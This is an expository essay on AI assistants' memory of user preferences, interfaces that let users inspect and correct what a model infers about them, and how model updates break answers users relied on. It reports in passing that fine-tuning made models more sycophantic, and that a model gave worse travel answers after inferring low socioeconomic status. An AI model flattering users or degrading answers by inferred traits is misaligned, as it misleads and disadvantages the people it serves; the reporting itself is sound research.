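Suppose the woman with the shellfish allergy has her assistant draft emails at work. In one week she cuts a message to a supplier, a project update, and a note to her manager by more than half each, and the assistant stores "prefers brevity". The next week she asks for a condolence letter to a colleague whose husband has died, and the assistant applies the stored preference and writes only two sentences.

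Several rules could explain her edits. She may like all writing short, or only work emails. She may dislike the pleasantries the assistant adds, or she may just have been busy that week. All of these fit the three emails, but they lead to different predictions about the letter. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the general problem: two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. For example, a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked its small classes, but the choice would also fit a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet.

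Seeing her shorten more work emails would not help the assistant learn whether she wants shorter condolence letters. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After she has shortened three emails out of three, it gives a (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80% chance that she will shorten the next one. Ten more shortened work emails would raise this to 93%, but the estimate would still apply only to work emails.

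An assistant that stores the right preference may still apply it in the wrong situation. The benchmark *PairPref* (2026) uses 1,227 pairs of situations to test whether models can tell when a valid preference should guide an answer. Models often picked the appropriate reply when given options, but when they wrote their own, they applied the preference in both situations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that models were about 40% behind people at judging which of several preferences applied. More capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more strongly to everything in the prompt. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models paid more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

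A user who asks the assistant about her preferences also would not learn whether it acts on them properly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference correctly but failed to act on it properly, especially in health and emotional matters.

To catch the mistake before it reached a grieving colleague, she would need to see four things.

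| Part | What the page could show | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Keep emails under about 80 words" | Reword or delete it |
| Evidence | The three emails, before and after her edits | Mark an edit as a one-off |
| Scope | Work emails; no evidence from personal letters | Limit the rule to work |
| Confidence | Fairly high for work emails, unknown elsewhere | Confirm or reject the rule |

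"Prefers brevity" gives her only a vague version of the first. The scope may matter most, and it can help the model as well as the reader. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the memories from the PersistBench benchmark grouped by area of life instead of in one list. The best format reduced the use of memories in the wrong area by 8.8% on average. The gain was modest but required no change to the model or the memories.

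### Preferences written from edits

One way to make a preference readable is to have a language model describe it in words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework for this called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER, which works as follows:

1. The user asks for an email or a summary and supplies the source text.
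2. CIPHER searches its history for the *k* most similar source texts and retrieves the preference stored with each.
3. A language model merges these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing".
4. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
5. The user edits the draft.
6. If the edits exceed a set threshold, the model writes a new description that explains them. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.

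The aim is to minimize the total amount of editing,

Σₜ Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*′ₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the draft in round *t*, *y*′ₜ is the user's edited version, and Δ counts the tokens (words or parts of words) that the user had to insert, delete or replace.

CIPHER ties each preference to the kind of text in which it arose, but this doesn't help right away. With *k* = 5 and only three emails in its history, it would retrieve all three for the condolence letter and make the same mistake. Once the woman lengthened the letter, CIPHER would store a second preference. A version that retrieves only the closest match could then apply that preference to the next condolence letter and keep work emails short.

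Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summaries and 200 rounds of emails. GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the source, such as informal emails to friends and respectful ones to superiors. The table shows the total amount of editing, measured in tokens.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference learned from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
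| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Compared with learning nothing, CIPHER cut editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Applying a single preference to every summary increased editing by 20%.

The descriptions were useful but not fully accurate. For research abstracts, CIPHER learned "concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis". The simulated user wanted emojis there, but wanted bullet points only for Wikipedia pages. A real user could spot this error and delete "bullet-point". In a small test, seven human evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 11 of 15 comparisons, but they did not have to read or correct any descriptions.

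Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticized the test because many of its preferences overlapped. Four of the five sets for summaries included "short", "brief" or "concise". Their method, PROSE, builds a description of the user's preferences from texts the user has written. It drafts a text from its current description, compares the draft with the user's version, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts and has a model score how well each of the user's relevant earlier texts supports each part, from −2 to +2. PROSE drops any part whose average score is too low.

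For the three work emails, PROSE might drop "mentions the deadline first" because only one email did so, but it would keep "short" because all three would give it a high score. Checking a preference against more examples filters out coincidences, but it can't show where the preference stops applying if it applies in every example. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on a new benchmark, again with a model in place of the user.

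Another solution is to record the circumstances of each edit. *DoubleAgents* (2025) prompts a model to summarize what the user changed and in what context, for example that she replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first writing to Jack about dates. A record such as "cut the pleasantries from an email to a supplier about a late delivery" is less elegant than "prefers brevity", but much harder to misapply to a condolence email.

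An edit may also not be worth storing as a preference. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users, who said an instruction counted as a preference only if it kept producing good results. The system therefore looks for instructions that have worked repeatedly and stores them with their context and evidence. Users can see the retrieved instructions beside a new prompt and drag them in or out before sending it.

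This puts the preference where the user is already looking. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) goes further by turning preferences in a prompt into sliders, menus and switches, and highlighting the parts of the output that each one affects. In a study with 12 people, these controls helped participants get closer to the result they wanted than prompting alone. A length slider set to "short" beside the condolence letter would show the woman both the problem and how to fix it.

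### Statements built from computer use

An assistant that watches everything a person does on a computer can infer far more than one that learns from edits. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built such a system, called a general user model or GUM. It turns screenshots, notifications and other material into statements about the user in five steps:

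1. Software converts what is on the screen into text.
2. An audit step blocks material that the user would probably not want recorded, such as a bank password.
3. A language model explains what the material suggests, writes a statement, and rates its confidence and how quickly the statement will go out of date.
4. A search finds similar statements already on file.
5. The model revises old and new statements together and updates their confidence.

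In one example, the model had recorded with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that a user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded him sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combined these two tentative observations into a stronger claim than either, revising its statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10.

A page called Memory lets users edit, delete or add statements. GUM stores the rule, the evidence and reasoning behind it, and the confidence, but it has no separate field for scope, the fourth item in the table above. A statement about short emails would therefore be limited to work only if the model wrote that limit into it.

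Eighteen people each gave GUM their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the statements it made about them. They rated 76% of these statements accurate, including all those in which GUM had the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well GUM's confidence matched its accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). GUM scored 0.17, where lower is better.

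Shaikh and colleagues call this well calibrated, but giving every statement 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18. In a later trial, in which GUM watched five people's screens for five days, 79% of statements were accurate and the score was 0.28. Giving every statement 79% confidence would have scored better, at 0.17. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence when an assistant acts on its guesses. On a settings page, however, low confidence numbers could lead people to dismiss true statements.

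Some mistakes were serious. GUM treated a phishing email as a sign of one participant's interests, with fairly high confidence. Other participants were uneasy about correct statements. In the five-day trial, GUM inferred that one person was unhappy with their job and that another felt stressed by unread messages. The person stressed by messages felt validated, but a third participant wanted to hide statements about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions.

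An interface could reasonably collapse such statements by default. Removing them from the page while the assistant still uses them would be worse, because the user could no longer correct them. The participant who wanted them hidden would also have lost the chance to find out why a suggestion was odd.

### Reading the model's own guesses

CIPHER and GUM both record their conclusions about the user as text. A model can also make assumptions about the user during a conversation without stating them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat interface with a side panel that shows what the model appears to assume about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

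The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and trained small classifiers, or probes, to read them:

1. Language models generated 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose traits the researchers had chosen.
2. The researchers added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal state at the last word.
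3. They trained a probe to recognize each category, such as "older adult", from that state.

A probe multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers in the state *x* by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

*p* = σ(⟨*x*, θ⟩)

Here θ is the list of weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The panel shows each trait's most likely category as a bar with a percentage and updates it as the conversation continues.

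Users can also pin a trait, for example by setting gender to male. The software then repeatedly shifts the model's internal state in the direction that a second set of probes associates with men, and the model rewrites its answer. Pinning changed answers in the expected way for 93% to 100% of test questions, depending on the trait.

Setting the user's socioeconomic status to low sometimes changed the model's answers in alarming ways. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model initially offered direct and connecting flights, but after the change its answer was that there were no direct flights. One study participant who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after making the same change. A list of saved memories would not have revealed this, because there were no saved memories to list.

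Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The probes had identified traits in at least 94% of the invented conversations. With real users, the probes were right 78% of the time after six turns, across age, gender and education. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

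A wrong guess could still be informative. One man noticed that the panel listed him as a woman while the model was suggesting dresses. The panel showed him the mistaken assumption the model was acting on, and he could change it with a click.

Participants strongly wanted to see the panel (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use its controls (6.0), though five found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of these guesses, which is risky because a model can guess someone's age correctly and still give wrong flight information. The controls gave participants a better basis for judging the chatbot. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman who also got better answers that way, was sad to learn that the settings that produced them did not match her own profile.

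TalkTuner covers four traits in one older model. If a company keeps a model's internal numbers private, only that company could offer the same panel for it. The effects of such guesses over longer use are also unknown. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial of personalized assistants with 992 people, but they told the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further. They describe inferred traits as an important gap in the research.

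### Whether people use the controls

The idea of letting people inspect a system's model of them is much older than chat assistants. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed it for teaching software in the 1990s. She called a user model "scrutable" if learners could examine it and see how the system had built it.

Online advertising later let many more people see their profiles. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the pages where Google and Facebook show users the interests inferred about them. People were often surprised by their profiles, and used the pages to understand or change them. Some found the profiles useful and others creepy.

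Monteiro and colleagues later adapted GUM to a person's exported ChatGPT history in a tool called the Reflective Layer. It first extracts what the person said, such as a request for help with a sick-leave note, and then infers what the person did not say, such as feeling under pressure to work while ill. Each inference has a confidence score, an estimate of its sensitivity and links to the original messages. Separating statements from inferences would help the woman with the emails, who would see "shortened three work emails" as an observation and "prefers brevity" as a guess.

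Eighteen regular ChatGPT users evaluated 215 inferences about themselves. They reacted more with curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They wanted inferences that misrepresented them to be corrected or removed. Some participants preferred to restrict who could see inferences that were accurate but that they did not want used freely. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the company running the chatbot doing so. Users would therefore need control over who can access an inference, as well as edit and delete buttons.

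Outside such a study, how many people make corrections depends partly on whether they have to look for the information themselves. Few people in the campus interviews by Zhang, Ye and colleagues had ever opened ChatGPT's memory page. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions they had each written two years earlier of how an AI should behave. Although 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, 47% edited it, mostly in small ways. The two results are not directly comparable, because the *PRISM-X* participants were paid and were reviewing their own words, but they suggest that asking people to check a short statement works better than leaving it in the settings.

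### Readable preferences and trained ones

Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to compare ways of personalizing a model, and the result is awkward for anyone who favours readable preferences. The participants, from 52 countries, had rated many chatbot replies in 2023. In 2025 they talked to four models without knowing which was which.

The first model was a generic one, Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the same model after fine-tuning (further training that changes its weights) on everyone's ratings together. The third also learned ten vectors, or lists of numbers, for each person and placed them before that person's prompts. The fourth was a generic model with a written description of the person in its prompt, which is closest to how assistants use memory now.

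| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with vectors for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People liked the fine-tuned models best, and a readable description of their preferences did worse than no personalization. But if an assistant stored a user's taste for short emails as ten vectors, the company could delete them, while the user could not read them or add "except in personal letters".

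Several details weaken the case against text. Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings, which requires no private profile of anyone. The personal vectors added only about 1.5 points, though Kirk and colleagues suggest they might add more in other settings. The prompted models also wrote the shortest first replies, which averaged 262 characters against 355 for the fine-tuned models, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by about 1.6. After adjustment for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the generic one in choices and rankings, while the model with personal vectors kept an advantage. The prompted models were also small, and the researchers had not optimized their prompts.

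Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both. Preferences measured over a few minutes may not reliably indicate what serves people over years.

Preferences stored as text can do harm when an assistant relies on them too heavily. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers written with and without memories. Answers with memories won 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt urged restraint, but only 34.6% when it urged personalization. This supports showing preferences and limiting their scope more than it supports hiding them in weights.

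Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study found it more acceptable for a system to ask for their preferences (74 out of 100) than to infer them from things like chat history or psychological traits (53). The fine-tuned models learned from ratings people had knowingly given, so their way of collecting information was acceptable, even though people couldn't read what the models had learned.

Some researchers are trying to make trained preferences easier to correct. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) reduces a preference to a pair, such as "restaurants" and "peanut-free", and edits the model to match without retraining it on whole conversations. An interface could show the user that pair. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) fine-tunes a model on the same kind of evidence that CIPHER uses, but this produces no description for an interface to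 show.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer the most promising compromise. Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The method then finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to each dimension. After the user makes a choice, the interface shows what the system would conclude, for example that she likes emotionally intense films. She can confirm this, remove it, or change "like" to "indifferent".

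Her corrections enter the calculation directly. The system looks for preference weights θ that minimize

prediction error + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when θ predicts her choices well, and the second penalizes extreme weights. In the third term, θ̄ summarizes her corrections, and μ sets how strongly they pull the result towards what she said.

In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, learning along the named dimensions improved predictions of participants' later choices, and participants' corrections could improve those predictions further. Participants also preferred the profiles this method produced. Because the preference model learns only along named dimensions, the profile shows every preference it has learned, but the model can't learn preferences that those dimensions don't cover. The dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the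 variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot replies, the case closest to emails and condolence letters.

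## Why a more accurate model can mislead experienced users

A model update changes everyone's assistant, while correcting a memory or a preference changes only one person's. Suppose the woman with the shellfish allergy has cooked from her assistant's recipes for a year. She has learned that the assistant is reliable about ingredients but often gets oven times wrong, so she checks only the times. Then the company switches to a model that makes fewer mistakes overall. The new model gets oven times right but occasionally overlooks the shrimp paste in a curry. If she keeps checking only the times, the new model is more dangerous for her because she won't be checking for the mistakes that could trigger her allergy.

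*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, she knows that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these mistakes, so she may keep trusting the predictions and make wrong decisions about some elderly patients.

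### What the same habit earns

The payoffs in the researchers' experiments show how costly this can be. A user earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for doing the task herself. Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an experienced user accepts exactly those 80. She earns 80 × $0.04 = $3.20.

The new model is right on 85 cases, but these include only 68 of the old 80. If she accepts the same 80 cases as before, she earns

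68 × $0.04 − 12 × $0.16 = $0.80

A newcomer who accepted everything would now earn $1.00, more than the expert. The new model is right on 85% of the cases the expert accepts (68 of 80) and 85% of the cases she does herself (17 of 20), so her rule no longer identifies cases where the model is more likely to be wrong.

She could eventually learn where the new model fails and earn $3.40 per 100 cases. But if that took her 100 cases, she would have lost $2.40 compared with keeping the old model. She would then gain 20 cents per 100 cases over the old model, so she would need another 1,200 cases to make up the loss. An update that kept all 80 right answers and added five would have avoided this loss.

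### Defining a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an updated program is backward compatible if older software still works with it. Let *h*₁(*x*) and *h*₂(*x*) be the old and new models' recommendations for case *x*. *A*(*x*, *u*) means that *u* is the right action for *x*, and *m*(*x*) means that the user's mental model tells her to trust the AI on *x*. An update is locally compatible with her mental model if, for every *x*,

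*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

In other words, the new model is right wherever the old one was right and she trusted it. A globally compatible update drops the condition about trust:

*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

If the new model got one oven time wrong that the old one got right, the update would not be globally compatible. It could still be locally compatible for the woman with the allergy, who checks oven times anyway. A globally compatible update is also locally compatible for every user. A company with millions of users can't easily track what each of them trusts, so global compatibility is the more practical goal.

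Few real updates are fully compatible, so the researchers measure how close an update comes. The compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases both models get right) / (cases *h*₁ gets right)

In the worked example, *C* = 68/80 = 0.85. Each right answer that turns wrong costs the user 20 cents, because she loses 16 cents instead of earning 4. If *C* were 0.8, she would earn nothing by keeping her old habit.

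Ordinary training minimizes a loss *L*, which measures the new model's errors and ignores the old model. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

*L*꜀ = *L* + λ*D*

*D* equals *L* for cases that the old model got right and zero for all others. An error on a case the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as any other error, or twice as much when λ = 1.

### An experiment with boxes

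The researchers tested whether incompatible updates hurt people's results by hiring online workers to play a game in which they labelled boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were assigned at random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. Workers could learn only which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. In each round they either accepted Marvin's advice or used a "compute" button that always gave the right answer, and then saw their reward.

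The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, in one of three ways:

- Marvin's errors stayed within the same kind of box.
- The errors shrank to part of the old group, such as from blue squares to small blue squares.
- Marvin began to make errors on boxes it had previously got right.

Compatible updates improved teams' results. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate. Their results recovered to a stable level as workers learned the new pattern.

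Learning was easier in the game than it is with an assistant, because Marvin's failures followed a simple rule and workers found out after every round whether they had been right to accept. Someone who asks an assistant about a pension may not discover a mistake for years. That delay would slow relearning, though she would also have had less chance to build accurate knowledge of the old model.

### How compatible ordinary retraining is

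Bansal and colleagues also tested whether standard methods produce compatible updates. They trained one classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on 200 examples and then another on 5,000. The table shows compatibility scores averaged over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
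| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The second classifier performed better overall in all six tests, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the first had gotten right. Smaller updates to better models may cause fewer of these new errors. The second classifier was trained on 25 times as much data, which is a drastic update, and the first was trained on only 200 examples, so it probably got many cases right by luck.

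Adding the penalty raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but pushing compatibility towards its maximum reduced accuracy more. The penalty also worked better than training the new classifier to imitate the old one. Full imitation copies the old classifier's mistakes, and even imitating only its correct answers copies its unreliable confidence scores.

### Applying the idea to language models

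A classifier that predicts deaths in hospital performs the same task every time, so developers can list typical cases and calculate a score. People can ask an assistant about anything, so no list can cover their future questions. Researchers use benchmarks instead, but an assistant's score then depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

People also extend their trust beyond the questions they have tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A high overall benchmark score is therefore little reassurance if the model's new errors are on questions people trust it to answer.

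Chance also affects the score, because a model's replies to the same question vary. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, its expected compatibility score with itself on that question is only 0.8. Researchers have to ask each question many times to separate real changes from chance.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how success rates on individual questions changed across two successive updates to OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

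| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
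| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every test, answers to some questions got worse, even when the average score rose. When the researchers randomly shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, their method found almost no changes, so luck does not explain these results. However, they chose tests on which the models still sometimes failed. Fewer answers would probably change on easier tests, where the models nearly always succeed.

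Asking each model only once would have been an unreliable way to detect changes. Across all the comparisons, including a direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, 202 results had reliably worsened. Comparing a single answer from each model identified 87 of them. It also flagged 88 others as having gone from right to wrong, although eight of those had improved.

Changes across a whole subject affect a user's mental model more than scattered changes on single questions, because people notice that an assistant is good at physics but don't remember how it did on each of 500 questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found such subject-wide changes in small open models. Llama 3.1 was slightly better than Llama 3 overall, but it got worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 overall but got worse in law. A law student who had learned to trust Qwen could not have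 seen this decline in the average score. Some of the shift on individual questions occurs because a question that the old model always got right can only stay the same or get worse, but this doesn't explain why Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law.

A model that is more accurate overall can also be much worse at a narrow task. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 84% on a physics test about motion graphs, up from GPT-4's 43%. But on one of the 26 questions, the success rate fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers.

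How a user phrases a request affects what an update breaks. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answered search queries, keeping the instructions the same across versions. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong, or nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right. (The paper calls the 28.0% a share of the old model's correct grades, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which is possible only if it is a share of all grades.) With more structured instructions, the figure was 11.5%. A smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, turned only 2.3% of grades wrong under the first set.

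Companies that build products on these models don't always check for such losses. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications replaced models that their providers had withdrawn. Only 4.5% of the matching change messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that what used to work still works.

An interface could warn users about the answers most likely to have got worse if software could identify them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to identify such answers with small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good predictor if the researchers already knew which questions the old model had got right. Without that knowledge, which an assistant would rarely have, it was only a little better than guessing. Sheng and Lu also tried sending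 the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

These studies measure models and do not show whether people keep their old habits after an update. Chat logs suggest that some people adjust. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varied their wording more than they had just before the switch, much as new users do. But these users had chosen to switch, so they knew the model was different. Varying their wording also doesn't mean that they checked answers more carefully.

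### When no single answer is right

Many requests have no single correct answer for a new model to get wrong. A condolence letter can be good in many ways, but a user may have come to expect a certain length or tone. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements for three tasks, such as warning travellers about the weather, and tested whether models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not.

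Models often met requirements that users hadn't stated, but updates made this less reliable. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one minor GPT-4o update, answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A user who liked the old layout may never have asked for it, because the model used it by default.

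This favours storing preferences. An entry such as "use short paragraphs with headings" makes an expectation explicit, so a new model is more likely to follow it. Storing every expectation would not work, though. Yang and colleagues found that models follow instructions less well as the list grows, with performance falling by up to 19%.

Users' expectations about an assistant's manner can matter as much as their expectations about its facts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 in 30 emotional-support scenarios, using another language model as the judge. GPT-5 scored much lower on restraint in giving advice, but the drop did not show in the overall score. GPT-5.4 later recovered most of it. Someone used to an assistant that mainly listened would probably have noticed the change, but a benchmark of right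 and wrong answers would not have shown it.

Whether an update counts as worse can also depend on the scoring rule. When Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences, GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in following instructions shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. These differences might break a program that reads the output, but a person might not notice them.

### What compatibility costs

Language-model researchers use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after an update. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language tasks even after very slight changes to training. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) developed a way to reduce them in models fine-tuned for a particular task. They train an adapter, a small add-on to the new model. For each token, training pulls the adapter towards the new model if the adapter already predicts the token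 correctly, and towards the old model if it doesn't.

The table shows results for a multiple-choice language test (HellaSwag) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Here negative flips are a share of all questions.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, language | 72.74% | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
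| Phi 1.5 to 2, language | 69.76% | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, mathematics | 30.02% | 48.18% | 50.68% | 5.88% | 4.17% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, mathematics | 3.41% | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

For Llama, MUSCLE cut negative flips by 40%, which raises the compatibility score from 0.86 to 0.92. Accuracy also rose, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from the two models. But in the last row, training partly towards Phi 1, which got almost every mathematics problem wrong, lowered accuracy by three points and prevented hardly any flips.

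Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when the new model can't be right, it should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it. This helps experienced users, but not newcomers, who haven't learned to handle that mistake. They also warn that their method could carry the old model's biases into the new one. Compatibility can also take more computing. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reduces flips in image classifiers but requires training an additional reference model.

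Compatibility matters most when an update brings only a small gain. With the payoffs from the box game, the user whose model went from 80 to 85 right answers needed 1,200 cases to recover from the disruption. Suppose the new model had instead been right on 98 cases, including 78 of the old 80. If she had kept her old habit, she would have earned $2.80 over the first 100 cases, 40 cents less than before. Once she had learned where the new model failed, she would have earned $3.92 per 100 and made up the loss within another 56 cases, so it would have been a mistake to hold the model back to protect two old right answers.

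## Telling users that behaviour has changed

When an update breaks some of the answers people relied on, the company can still tell them what has changed. For example, a woman with a shellfish allergy needs to know that her assistant's new model gets oven times right but sometimes overlooks the shrimp paste in a curry. How much she learns depends on how the company releases the update.

| Method | What she might see | What she would still have to work out |
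|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Nothing | That anything has changed |
| Notice | "You're now using our new model" | What has changed, and whether it affects her |
| Release notes | "More reliable cooking times" | Which mistakes are new |
| Side-by-side demonstration | The old and new recipes for the same curry | Whether other recipes have the same problem |
| Choice of version | A menu offering both models | Which model to use for which task |

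In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested against 20 products. Under Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", designers should limit disruptive changes to a system's behaviour, and compatible updates are one way to do this. Under Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes", they should tell the user when the system "adds or updates its capabilities".

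The examples for these guidelines are modest. A music service refreshed the list below a chosen song but not the one above it, and a navigation app used pop-ups for new features that needed the user's attention. Neither covers a system that gets worse at something or changes its manner. The guidelines also don't specify what a notice should contain.

### Whether people notice a silent update

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether users notice changes that matter to them, as a company might assume they do. The study had 252 participants, who used face recognition to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, software searched a database for other photos of the same person, using a Microsoft model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random. After each trial except the first, participants said whether the model had changed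 since the previous one.

Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of their answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not. A user's feeling that an assistant has changed is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20. Participants could see the number of results for each trial when they compared the two, but they relied mostly on how accurate each model had seemed. Nearly every trial used a different photograph, which made the comparison harder, but people also rarely ask an assistant exactly the same question twice.

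Participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, at 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. But they identified only slightly more of the correct matches in the search results with the new model (63%) than with the old one (56%), and they accepted false matches about as often with both. Their belief that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did.

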